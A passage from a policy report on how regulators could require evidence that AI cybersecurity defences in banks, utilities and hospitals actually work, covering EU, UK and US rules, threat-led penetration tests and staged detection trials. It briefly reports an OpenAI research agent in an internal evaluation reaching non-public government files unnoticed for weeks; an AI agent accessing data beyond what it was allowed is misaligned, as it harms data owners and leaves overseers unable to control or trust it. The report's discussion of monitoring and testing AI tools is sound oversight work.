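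Each failure would probably cost more than €100 million if many happened at once, so the average loss would probably not be the same in both cases. When one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can go to the next hospital and engineers can come from elsewhere, but neither is possible when every hospital in the region loses its computers on the same morning. McKenzie's trouble with cash was a small example, because customers whose own bank had failed went to the few branches still working until some of those ran out of notes.

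If a simultaneous failure cost each operator €160 million instead of €100 million, the added exposure would cost €3.2 million a year, more than the €3 million benefit. The break-even chance would fall from 3% to about 1.9%. The tool would no longer be worth having, even though its flaws and detection rate had not changed, because every other operator had bought it too.

Popularity may also raise the chance of a failure. An attacker who needs months to find a way into a product gains far more if the product protects 300 companies than if it protects one. AI has made that work easier, so a rare product gets less protection from its obscurity.

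Sharing a supplier also has advantages. A large vendor that sees a new attack at one customer can protect all the others within minutes, and it can afford better engineers than 20 small rivals could. A small water company that chose an obscure product to be different might be much easier to break into. A fault in a shared product doesn't have to affect every customer. Dividing Parametrix's estimate of the total loss by its average loss per affected company suggests that about 124 companies were affected, fewer than half of the 298 that were customers.

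Several precautions reduce the risk without giving up those advantages. Vendors can release updates in stages, as CrowdStrike says it now does. The FCA also advises firms to test updates themselves and phase releases across groups of users, and reports that firms have considered keeping some devices on a different operating system. A bank might, for example, run a quarter of its tellers' workstations on a second system, so that every branch could still hand out cash if the first one failed. The bank would have to pay for the second system every year, though it would rarely need it.

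An operator doesn't bear the extra harm when a neighbouring hospital has nowhere to send its patients. It usually doesn't know what its neighbours have bought either, so it can't calculate the risk. A supervisor is better placed to do so. The ECB, for example, already holds plans from all the large euro-area banks and could count how many name the same supplier for AI-enabled defence.

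## What AI rules currently require of security tools

The ECB could count how many banks depend on one supplier's AI defence, but that wouldn't show whether the tool works. Most AI rules don't cover AI defences, though such rules seem the natural place to require evidence that the tools work. The few that do cover them mainly require operators to describe the tools they have.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers security tools

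The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and its infrastructure entry covers AI used as a "safety component" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry doesn't mention banks or hospitals.

High-risk status would give buyers much of the evidence they now lack. The provider would have to test the system against measures chosen in advance, state its accuracy in the instructions, and design it so a person can oversee it. A water company could then at least compare the stated accuracy of two products.

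Since it passed in 2024, the EU AI Act has excluded components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from its high-risk category, under Recital 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on draft guidelines, applies this exclusion to a system that watches a grid operator's network traffic and alerts security staff to intruders, the most common type of AI defence. Trade articles sometimes wrongly report that security tools are high-risk. For example, The Next Web's *Why 2026 will be the year of governed cybersecurity AI* (2026) says high-risk AI "encompasses many security automation tools".

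The Next Web's article also describes a vendor's platform that automatically produces the audit trail other EU security laws require. A manager who believed the mistaken claim about high-risk tools might buy such a product, thinking it was compulsory.

The word "solely" leaves some doubtful cases. For example, a detector might learn how the 100 sensor readings in a pumping station move together. A vendor could sell it to catch an attacker who fakes a flow reading, or to warn staff before a pipe bursts. The Commission treats an AI pressure sensor in a water system as high-risk, so the burst-warning version probably would be too. Because the status depends on the purpose the vendor declares, vendors have a reason to declare only cybersecurity. A vendor that advertises both uses can't easily claim the exclusion.

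In its examples for the electricity grid, the Commission classifies one system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk because it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown. It classifies another anomaly detection system as not high-risk because a human operator checks the anomalies and the system only informs the operator's decisions. The examples are hard to tell apart, since many control-room tools would fit both descriptions.

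Tools that act on the network are harder to classify. The Commission's example of an exempt security product only raises alerts and runs independently of the systems that control the grid. Suppose another product blocks suspicious commands, and it blocks the command that closes a chlorine valve. The Act's definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, so the product might be high-risk, but recital 55 suggests that it isn't. The definition is in an article, which outranks a recital, but the vendor would still have a good argument that the product isn't high-risk.

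According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing on the draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, an AI system falls under the infrastructure entry only if its user is a "critical entity", an organisation its government has designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same pressure monitor could therefore be high-risk at one water company and exempt at a smaller one nearby. Operators don't have to tell vendors whether they have this status. They can instead require high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents, so a vendor may not know whether its product is high-risk for any of its customers.

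### The dates and the exemption for older systems

Even high-risk systems do not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. These were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Legislators gave delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as the main reasons. The Next Web's March article gave the old date, which was correct at the time.

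The 2026 regulation also exempts systems already on sale from the high-risk requirements. A vendor that sells one unit of a pressure monitor in November 2027 can keep selling that model for years without meeting them, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption rewards vendors for launching early. It also penalises a vendor that substantially improves an old product, because the product must then meet every requirement at once. Vendors that update their models monthly will have to judge when the updates add up to a significant change.

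High-risk status also would not usually require an outside assessment. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems such as face recognition can require an independent assessor, so the maker of the pressure monitor would assess its own product.

One duty in the AI Act does apply to ordinary AI defences. Since February 2025, organisations that provide or use AI systems have had to address their staff's understanding of AI. The original text required them to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. The 2026 regulation requires them only to take measures that support it, without having to guarantee any particular level. An hour's training on how to question a triage agent's decisions would probably satisfy the revised duty.

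Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including security tools, whether or not they use AI. From December 2027, makers of intrusion detection systems will generally need an outside assessment before selling them in the EU. That should leave attackers fewer ways in through these products, but the assessment covers how well a product resists attack, not how many attacks it detects.

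### New York's inventory of utility AI

The broadest AI rule for infrastructure operators comes from New York State. On 17 September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, ordered 12 electricity, gas and water companies to report all their uses of AI by 16 November. *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026), an article by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, quotes the main requirements. For each use, a company must describe the system, its purpose and the level of human oversight. By the same date, it must separately file its AI policies, including how it verifies systems, tests them before use and lets staff override them.

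The order calls for "all use cases of AI systems in their operations", with no exception for cybersecurity, so a utility should list its triage agent alongside its demand forecasts. A cautious lawyer might argue that software on the office network isn't part of "operations", or ask the commission to keep the security entries confidential, since a public list of a utility's defences would help an attacker.

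Walton (2026) calls the exercise an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, but the companies report on themselves, and the second filing covers their testing methods rather than the results. A utility could truthfully report that it tests every detector before installing it without disclosing that its current one missed two in five staged attacks.

The inventory should still be useful. It could show the commission how many of the 12 companies rely on the same supplier and which AI features vendors have added to existing software, if the utilities know about those features. However, an expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that few utilities could work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done or why. That is one person's judgement, but a utility in this position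 could complete the inventory without knowing how its tools behave.

A list also goes out of date. Dennis Dibari, who presented the order for the regulator's staff, called it "step zero" and planned to propose that utilities update the list as new uses appear. The commission's chair, Rory Christian, spoke of reports every six months, but the order requires only the two November filings.

Ampyx Cyber worries that an AI system can change its behaviour between reports, and gives an example from Australia. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing research in one of the company's internal evaluations gained access to non-public files on a government Medicare statistics site. OpenAI, which was running the agent itself, said it didn't learn of this until 11 August. A utility that rents an agent from a vendor will usually see less of what the agent does than its developer can, so it could easily miss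 a similar incident between two half-yearly reports that both describe the agent as supervised.

Arizona has taken a softer approach. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) announced an investigation into how AI could help utilities deliver energy and water "More Efficiently and Reliably". The inquiry collects information and doesn't oblige utilities to test anything. The announcement's title suggests the commission is more interested in encouraging AI than in checking it, although it describes the plants concerned as critical infrastructure.

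### The UK amendment

Britain may gain a way to examine the companies that supply the models used in AI defences. On 12 October 2026, the UK's minister for AI told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI developers to assess the risks of their own products (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The minister also promised to consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the UK's security rules for essential services, could better protect against new threats.

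The government proposed an amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment's purpose is to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would settle the details in secondary legislation, after consulting industry.

Critics see a much larger power. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. Both accounts may be right, because a broad power can have a narrow stated purpose, and the regulations that will limit it don't exist yet.

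Smith also objects that the rules could delay British access to the best models, which defenders need as much as anyone. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Those delays came before the amendment, so they can't show its effect. A short delay would matter little to an operator that pilots a new tool for several months anyway, but it could matter to a bank trying to find flaws in its own code before attackers do.

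The bill isn't law yet. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December.

The bill's general reporting duties may matter more for AI defences than the AI amendment. Regulated organisations would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. This would apply even to incidents that compromised a system's security without interrupting the service, so an operator that discovered an intruder in its AI monitoring tool might have to report it even if the power stayed on. There is currently hardly any public record of such cases. Firms that run other companies' IT would also have to inform customers probably harmed by an incident, which would help a small water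 company that can't monitor its provider.

### Certificates, guidance and promised auditors

Even without a legal requirement, an operator can ask a vendor for evidence, and a certificate is the easiest kind to supply. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is for organisations that develop or use AI. As with ISO 27001, the standard concerns management, and the organisation chooses its own controls and which part of its business the certificate covers.

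Under one of the standard's controls, the organisation defines and documents how it verifies and validates its AI systems, but the standard sets no minimum for the results because it has to suit systems as different as a hospital's appointment chatbot and a bank's fraud detector. A vendor whose detector missed 40% of attacks could hold the certificate, provided that it had measured the miss rate and accepted the risk under its own procedures. The certificate might also cover only the team that runs the vendor's customer-service chatbot. An operator would learn more by asking for the validation records.

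In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of its *Cyber AI Profile*, which deals with AI defences more directly. It applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The framework lists outcomes, such as monitoring networks for harmful events, and each organisation judges how far it has achieved them. The profile can help an operator decide what to consider before buying an AI defence, but it is voluntary and sets no minimum detection rate or maximum number of false alarms.

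In 2025, NIST also began adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including AI agents. The adapted controls are meant to reduce the systems' attack surface, for example by restricting what an agent can access. As with the Cyber Resilience Act, a tool could satisfy every control and still miss most intruders.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six AI developers in the United States (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement implements voluntary commitments that companies signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies will choose their own auditors, as the factories in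 Gujarat did.

Such an audit might reveal weak security at a company whose model many AI defences use, which would be valuable to every operator relying on those defences. It wouldn't cover the harness a security vendor builds around the model, although the harness largely determines how well the product works. Tsegai and colleagues' good and bad triage designs used the same model, so an audit of that model's developer couldn't have shown which design was better.

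### What New York City's audit law produced

New York City has more experience with compulsory AI audits than most governments. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results.

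The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the tool selects a group by the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. If the tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8 (0.24 ÷ 0.30). Unlike the state's order to utilities, the law therefore requires a measured result, but it sets no ratio below which the employer must stop using the tool.

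Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these audits. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices telling applicants about the tool.

The 4.6% of employers that published an audit isn't a compliance rate, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a person's decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. If one in ten of the employers used a covered tool, about 39 should have published an audit, and nearly half of them did. If half used one, only about 9% of those complied. The researchers used the term "null compliance" for this problem, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

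The city's enforcement did little to clear this up. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the responsible city department relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

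Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, which probably explains much of the shortage of complaints. The public would be even less likely to notice an AI security tool that worked badly, because a power company's customers never see its alarms. An operator could also avoid the rules, as the employers could, if it were allowed to decide for itself whether its security product counted as AI.

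### Tools without a rule and rules without a test

The table compares what each text would demand of an operator or vendor with an ordinary AI defence, as of early December 2026.

| Text | Does it reach AI defences? | Evidence it requires | Minimum performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Not if solely for cybersecurity | Stated accuracy, tests and technical documents, from December 2027 | Set by the provider |
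| EU AI Act, staff knowledge | Yes | Measures to support AI literacy | None |
| New York utility order | Yes, at 12 companies | List of uses and description of policies | None |
| UK amendment | Possibly, through the model's developer | Undecided | Undecided |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, if the vendor or operator chooses | Records of AI management | None |
| NIST's draft profile | Yes, but voluntary | Self-assessment | None |
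| White House accord | Only the developers of some models | Outside audit of internal controls | Not yet published |
| New York City's hiring law | No | Published bias measurements | None |

A power company in Texas could install a learned network baseline, an AI endpoint product and a triage agent without having to meet any binding AI rule in this table. In Germany, the same company would have to give its staff some AI training, and in New York it might have to list the three tools. Banks have somewhat more to do, because the ECB encouraged AI tools but also called for assessing and validating them. However, it did not specify a result that a validated tool must achieve. CISA's advice to set a performance threshold in advance comes closer to doing so, but it is voluntary.

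The exclusions also don't depend on how much harm a tool can do. The cybersecurity exclusion in recital 55 treats a sensor that reads copied traffic the same as an agent that can unlock accounts or block commands, though the agent can do far more harm. Legislators had a sensible reason to keep security software out of a law about physical safety, since heavy paperwork could slow urgent defensive work. But as a result, the two laws in the table that require measured performance don't cover ordinary AI defences, and the rules that do cover them can be met with training, lists and descriptions of policy.

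## Writing assurance rules that reward working defences

A better rule would make a working defence the cheapest way to comply. Regulators could come closer to that by making eight choices about what they require, how they test it and how soon they want it. European financial supervisors already make some of these choices, though each has drawbacks.

### Requiring a result, not a product

A regulator can remove much of the pressure to buy AI by requiring a result and letting companies choose how to achieve it. A rule might require a power company to detect at least four in five staged intrusions within an hour. A substation with a few dozen predictable connections might manage that with a handwritten list of allowed connections, while a large office network might need machine-learning software. Managers could no longer justify a hasty purchase by claiming that the rule required AI.

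DORA, the EU's financial resilience law, tends toward this approach. Eurofi's *Cyber-resilience* (2025), the summary of a debate at a financial industry forum, lists a focus on outcomes rather than prescriptive rules among the law's main features. But letting organisations choose their means isn't enough, because an outcome-based rule works only if an outsider can measure the outcome. The HIPAA Security Rule also lets hospitals choose their technology, and Angst and colleagues still found signs that some hospitals had adopted it for show.

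Some operators would also rather have a short list of prescribed controls. A water company with one IT employee may not know how to reach a detection target, but it can follow an instruction to install critical patches within two weeks. The insurance claims for Cyber Essentials suggest that such a list does some good. Prescriptive rules therefore seem right for basic controls, and outcome-based rules for detection, where the best tool depends on the network.

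### Threat-led penetration tests

Measuring detection requires testing it on the operator's own systems, because the same detector can do very well at one plant and badly at another. The most developed model is the threat-led penetration test, an authorised simulated attack on live systems. Dutch financial institutions and authorities began a programme of these tests in 2016, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), and the ECB published a European version, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The tests were voluntary until DORA required certain institutions to take one at least every three years. About 80 banking groups have already been told they must take one, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026).

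The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) describes how a test runs at the largest euro-area banks. Only a small group inside the bank, the control team, knows about it. A test manager from the authorities approves the scope, which makes it harder for the bank to leave out its weakest unit. Outside specialists study the bank as a real attacker would and write attack scenarios, which outside testers then carry out on live systems. This phase lasts at least 12 weeks, according to *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, a page on the anonymous reference site DORA TLPT. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them help, such as a working login, so that the test still shows what happens once an intruder is inside.

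The bank's security staff normally don't know the attack is a simulation. When it ends, they and the testers write reports and replay the attack together, step by step. The bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses, and its supervisors assess the results and the plan. A test can crash live systems or damage data, so the control team may pause it at any time.

After the test, the authorities issue an attestation confirming only that it followed the rules, so a bank whose staff never noticed the attackers can still receive one. This is deliberate. *Threat Intelligence Based Ethical Red teaming (TIBER)*, the Dutch central bank's page on its voluntary programme, explains that institutions cannot pass or fail, because the aim is to find weaknesses.

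Individual results stay secret, but British regulators publish a yearly summary of their own programme, CBEST. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) draws on 13 tests, in which the attackers succeeded with 469 tactics, or about 36 per test. Readers can't calculate a detection rate from this, because the summary doesn't give how many tactics failed or how many the defenders noticed. Some of the tactics, such as collecting employees' names from public websites, probably did little harm by themselves.

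The weaknesses are more informative than the total. Some firms' monitoring was poorly tuned and missed the early stages of an attack. This included endpoint detection, which an auditor would tick off as present. Staff at some firms kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks barely checked who was calling. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* notes that such gaps persist even at some of the world's most heavily regulated institutions.

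The British results show that these tests can expose a detection product that doesn't work. They are much weaker evidence that testing makes firms safer, because the summary doesn't compare breaches at tested and untested firms. Regulators have also kept finding gaps in basic defences. The Bank of England advises firms to check that a fix has reduced their exposure, not just that somebody has installed it.

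### A utility tests a monitoring tool

A full threat-led test takes months and covers a whole organisation. An operator can run a smaller trial to find out whether one AI defence works. Suppose an electric utility has to monitor its internal network under CIP-015-1, and its engineers already rely on alerts based on a list of permitted connections. A vendor offers a tool that learns what normal traffic looks like.

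The utility gives the tool read-only access through a one-way link that carries copies of traffic out. The tool runs beside the existing list for six months, and only a project team sees its alerts. It raises four false alarms a day, which take one person about an hour to check. The control room works as before, so nobody loses protection if the tool turns out to be useless.

The team then freezes the tool's settings, because a tool set to flag all traffic would catch every attack, and stages 14 attacks. An outside tester chooses them, so that the vendor can't prepare, and makes them as different from one another as possible. To avoid harming the plant, the engineers insert most of the attacks into recorded traffic and run it through both the tool and the list. They stage a few harmless ones live, for example by plugging an unknown laptop into a spare port.

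If the tool catches all 14, the utility can say with 95% confidence that it catches more than 80% of attacks like these. A tool that caught 80% or fewer would have at most a 0.8^14 chance of a perfect score, or about 4.4%. Thirteen attacks wouldn't be enough, because 0.8^13 is about 5.5%. The table gives the number of attacks needed for higher targets and for a test that allows one miss.

| Detection rate to demonstrate with 95% confidence | Attacks needed if the tool misses none | Attacks needed if it may miss one |
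|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |

A test this small will also reject good tools. A tool that truly catches 95% of attacks would catch all 14 only about 49% of the time. If the utility staged 22 attacks and allowed one miss, the same tool would pass about 70% of the time, which may justify the eight extra attacks. The utility has to choose the number in advance, because adding attacks after a miss makes a poor tool more likely to pass.

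The trial also shows whether the tool is worth having. If the list caught nine of the 14 attacks, the tool catches five more for an hour's work a day. If the list also caught all 14, the utility could comply without buying anything, provided the regulator accepts non-AI means.

All of this assumes that the simulated attacks resemble real ones. Suppose a tool catches 80% of attacks like the simulated ones but none of the kinds the tester never thought of. If those kinds make up a fifth of real attacks, the tool catches only 64% of all real attacks (0.8 × 0.8). Running more simulations cannot rule this out, but the utility can reduce the risk by using attacks from recent incident reports and changing testers from time to time.

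### Retesting after updates

A vendor that updates its model monthly will release 36 versions between two compulsory DORA tests, and a 12-week staged attack would test about three of them. A rule could instead require a short retest after each significant update. The utility already has recordings of its staged attacks, so it could replay them against the new version within a day.

If the updated tool misses an attack that its predecessor caught, the update has probably made it worse. This comparison is much more sensitive than a test with new attacks, where a miss might just be bad luck. It works best for detectors that give the same answer every time. A triage agent built on a language model may answer differently on each run, so the utility would have to repeat each attack several times. The utility should also replace some of the recordings every few months, or the vendor may improve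 the tool only on those 14 attacks.

Retesting delays updates, and some updates are urgent because they help the tool recognise a new attack. A read-only tool can reasonably be updated at once and retested the next day, since a bad version can do little more than raise false alarms or miss an attack. A tool that can block traffic or shut down computers should pass the retest before an update is installed. That would delay its protection by a day, but the July 2024 outage showed how much damage an untested file can do in an hour.

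### Who tests and who pays

Under DORA, banks choose and pay their own testers, although the test manager can object to a choice and the contract should rule out conflicts of interest. A security regulator could copy the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors by charging operators a fee, assigning testers from an approved list, and having a second tester repeat one test in ten.

In *Financial Stability Report 50* (2025), Konrad Richter and Romana Wellischowitsch of Austria's central bank, the OeNB, warn that banks often hire security firms they already know to test their defences. Some of those firms helped to build the defences they are testing, and have little reason to expose their own mistakes. Richter and Wellischowitsch recommend rotating firms, preferring testers who had no part in building the defences, and writing contracts that reward testers for finding serious weaknesses.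 They argue from experience and do not count how often this has gone wrong.

AI defences are easier to re-check than most of what a security auditor examines, because two testers who run the same version of a detector on the same recording should get nearly the same score.

Random assignment also has drawbacks. A tester new to a power plant needs weeks to learn how it works, and can do serious damage by misunderstanding it. The operator should be able to reject a tester who lacks experience with its equipment, as long as it can't choose the replacement.

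### Penalties for failing

A test changes behaviour only if the result matters to the operator. The invented power company described earlier preferred a useless product, at a total of €5.0 million a year, to a real programme at €5.4 million. Suppose the company were tested every three years, each failure cost €3 million, and the useless product always failed. Penalties would average €1 million a year, raising the useless product's total to €6.0 million. The real programme would then be cheaper even if it failed one test in five, at a total of €5.6 million a year.

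The regulator still has to punish companies that have no detection at all. If the test replaced every other requirement, the company could buy nothing, pay the €1 million penalty and spend only €5.0 million in total. To prevent that, the expected penalty would have to exceed €1.4 million a year, and more if the real programme sometimes failed. A rule that lets companies choose how to comply therefore needs heavier penalties than one that also requires a product.

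Penalties could undermine the threat-led tests, however. Richter and Wellischowitsch worry that banks will aim only to pass compulsory tests, designing gentle scenarios and writing reports that hide their weaknesses. They recommend separating the team that runs the tests from the supervisors who inspect the bank. The Dutch central bank already does this. In *We always work with code names*, an interview for the Dutch insurers' association (Verbond van Verzekeraars), one of the central bank's test managers stresses that the team is not part of supervision.

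A regulator could deal with this by fining operators only for things they can't usefully hide. The detection trial could have a pass mark and a penalty, because another tester can check its numerical result. The open-ended threat-led test could have no pass mark, with a penalty only for leaving a serious finding unfixed. Capita's testers had reported a weakness seven months before attackers probably exploited it, and fining that kind of neglect would not discourage anyone from looking for weaknesses.

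### Privileges and fallbacks

A new tool should start with as little power as possible and gain more only after passing tests. This limits the damage that an attacker or a bad update can do through it.

A tool that has to wait for a person's approval at three in the morning may act too late to stop an intruder. The operator can reduce this problem by deciding separately for each action whether the tool needs approval. It might let the tool isolate office laptops without approval after a few months, but never the workstation that monitors a chemical-dosing pump.

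The operator also needs a way to run without the tool, in case the vendor suffers an outage or withdraws the product. The closest precedent is a stress test in which 109 banks had to assume that all their preventive measures had failed and explain how they would recover (ECB, 2024). Twenty-eight of them had more extensive testing. The ECB found that banks had recovery plans but needed to improve them, starting with how they would keep operating after a hack, according to Reuters' *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks*.

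A fallback plan that exists only on paper offers little protection. To test it, the utility could switch off the AI tool for one day every quarter without warning the control room, stage an attack, and measure how long staff take to notice it using the older list. Such drills use scarce staff time, and an operator that has to keep two monitoring systems will save less from the new one. For a small operator, that may be a good reason to keep only the simpler system.

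### Reporting a tool's failures

A single operator will rarely see enough attacks to discover that its tool is failing. DORA requires financial firms to report major incidents to the authorities. Firms reported 3,383 in 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). At that rate, a firm would have, on average, one major incident every five or six years, but 200 firms with the same product would have about 36 a year between them.

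If each report stated which AI defence was running, whether it raised an alert and whether it made the incident worse, supervisors could notice a failing product within months. They would also begin to collect the missing evidence on how often attackers enter through these tools. A firm should report a harmful update or a successful prompt injection even if customers noticed nothing, because a threshold based on disruption would exclude most warning signs.

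Attackers could use such reports to find firms that rely on a weak product. Supervisors could keep the details confidential and publish totals once the vendor has fixed the problem. Underreporting is harder to prevent. An operator that must report every failure may prefer not to look for any, so attacks that a product misses in the operator's own tests probably shouldn't count as incidents.

### Deadlines by stage

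A single deadline for full deployment encourages an operator to wait and then buy in a hurry. Deadlines for separate stages require an early start, and the first can be one that the operator meets without a new product. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Robert Lee (2026) argues that operators should know what is happening on their control networks before they expand their use of AI. He has a commercial interest in that advice because he runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial plants, but it is hard to see how anyone could judge a detector without that knowledge.

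The table shows how a rule might apply this to the utility. The months are illustrative and count from the date the rule takes effect.

| Deadline | What the utility must show | What a new AI tool may do |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | A list of devices and permitted connections, with alerts for anything else | Read copied traffic |
| Month 18 | Results of staged attacks, for whatever method it uses | Read copied traffic and raise alerts |
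| Month 24 | Fixes for what the tests missed, and a successful drill without the tool | Propose actions that staff approve |
| After that | A retest following each significant update | Take the low-risk actions it has passed tests for |

No row requires the utility to buy AI. If a tool fails its trial at month 17, the utility can rely on the list and write further rules for the attacks the list missed. Staged deadlines create more paperwork, though, and a regulator with few staff may end up checking dates instead of results. It would be better to set only a few deadlines and inspect every one.

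A broader argument supports setting the early deadlines soon. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) propose that the United States build resilience measures into infrastructure AI now, before doing so becomes too costly or impractical. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on a security problem they still struggle with.

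The comparison supports the fallback drills in particular, because an operator can easily practise running without a tool in the tool's first year but may be unable to once the people who knew the old system have retired. It is a weaker argument for writing detailed technical rules early. A 1990s rule that named the best firewall of the day would now be outdated, but one that required utilities to be able to disconnect and keep running would still be useful.

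Pendleton and colleagues also argue that AI investment has enough momentum to withstand the added burden of resilience measures. That is plausible for companies raising hundreds of billions of dollars, but a rural water company gets none of that money. For the argument to hold for small operators, vendors should pay for some of the testing, for example by supplying a test copy of every update and covering the cost of the retest.

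The paper is mainly about AI that runs core operations, where a failure could directly cut off power or water. A detector that only watches traffic is easier to remove, so the argument applies more strongly to a tool that has gradually gained the ability to act.

### Compliance records that software can read

An inspector who visits once a year may see records that are out of date. Continuous compliance is the idea that software should keep these records current. They use a common format, such as the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) from NIST, so that a program can compare what an operator has with what a rule requires. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, published its security requirements in OSCAL in September 2025.

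Plants are difficult to cover in this way because a program that actively probes old control equipment can disrupt it. In *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL*, Muth and Margraf (2026) tried a method that only reads documents. Language-model agents turned a written description of a plant into a list of equipment. The software then looked up each item's known flaws in official databases and used the results to produce a security plan and an assessment report for auditors.

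Muth and Margraf tested the method five times on an invented water utility. It found 90% of the known flaws it should have found, and it didn't invent any because it could only report flaws it had looked up. But the model got about one in eight items wrong when reading the description, so 8.5% of the reported flaws were real but irrelevant to the plant. An engineer who knows the equipment could correct the list fairly quickly, since the mistakes mostly occur in that first reading.

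The software also ranks flaws by their importance to a plant, not just by their official severity score, which runs from 0 to 10. It raises any score below 5 to 5, then multiplies the result by up to 1.5 for equipment close to the physical process and by another 1.5 if the equipment is visible from the internet. A flaw with a score of 4 in a pump controller inside the network gets 7.5 (5 × 1.5), while one with a score of 7 in an office computer stays at 7. The software adds a bonus if there is evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw. A small utility could use this ranking to decide what to fix first.

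The method has a serious limit as assurance because it starts from the operator's own description. If nobody recorded a remote connection that a contractor installed in 2019, the software won't find it. An operator that only wants to look compliant could also produce perfect records more cheaply than before. Machine-readable records would be much more useful if they included measurements, such as how many staged attacks the current version of each detector caught and how long staff took to respond to last month's alerts. A supervisor could then request these figures monthly instead of waiting for the next audit.

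### Small budgets and too few testers

Testing costs money that small operators may not have. Securify's *The CISO's guide to Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, a security firm's advice to banks, estimates that a threat-led test takes about nine months and costs between €100,000 and €150,000. Spread over three years, a mid-range test would cost about €42,000 a year. A water company that spends €200,000 a year on security would use about a fifth of that budget on testing, and the money would probably do more good spent on patching.

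In *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors*, Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma (2026) reviewed 45 studies and identified heavy compliance burdens on smaller firms as one of three main obstacles to responsible AI. They recommend matching the rules to the level of risk. British regulators did something similar with penetration tests in 2024, when they introduced STAR-FS to bring threat-led testing to a wider range of financial firms than the existing CBEST scheme covers.

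Small utilities could share most of the cost of testing. Fifty water companies with similar equipment could pay for one library of recorded attacks, and each could measure false alarms by running the tool on its own traffic for a month. The shared results would be somewhat less accurate, since a detector may behave differently at each site, but they would be much better evidence than the vendor's marketing. A company that can't afford this has a strong reason to stay with simple monitoring, and the rule should allow it to.

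A shortage of testers may limit testing more than money does. If the 80 banking groups each take a test every three years, they will need about 27 tests a year. DORA TLPT counts more than 100 voluntary tests over the six years after the ECB published its framework, or roughly 17 a year. These 80 groups alone would raise demand by more than half, before counting insurers, stock exchanges and any power companies that a similar rule might cover. MyBusinessFuture's *DORA Threat-Led-Penetration-Tests Q1 2026*, a trade article, reports that the main delays in early DORA tests came while specialists adapted attacker profiles to each institution, not during the attacks.

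The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) can ease some of this pressure by letting authorities in different EU countries rely on one another's tests, so a bank active in several countries needn't repeat them. AI could also do some of the testing. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network without human help, and an agent built on a model like it could attack a replica of a utility's network far more cheaply than a human team. Few operators would want to run such an agent on a working plant, though. Until there are more testers, regulators should reserve full threat-led tests for the most important operators and ask others only for the smaller detection trial.

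### Operators that prepare only for the test

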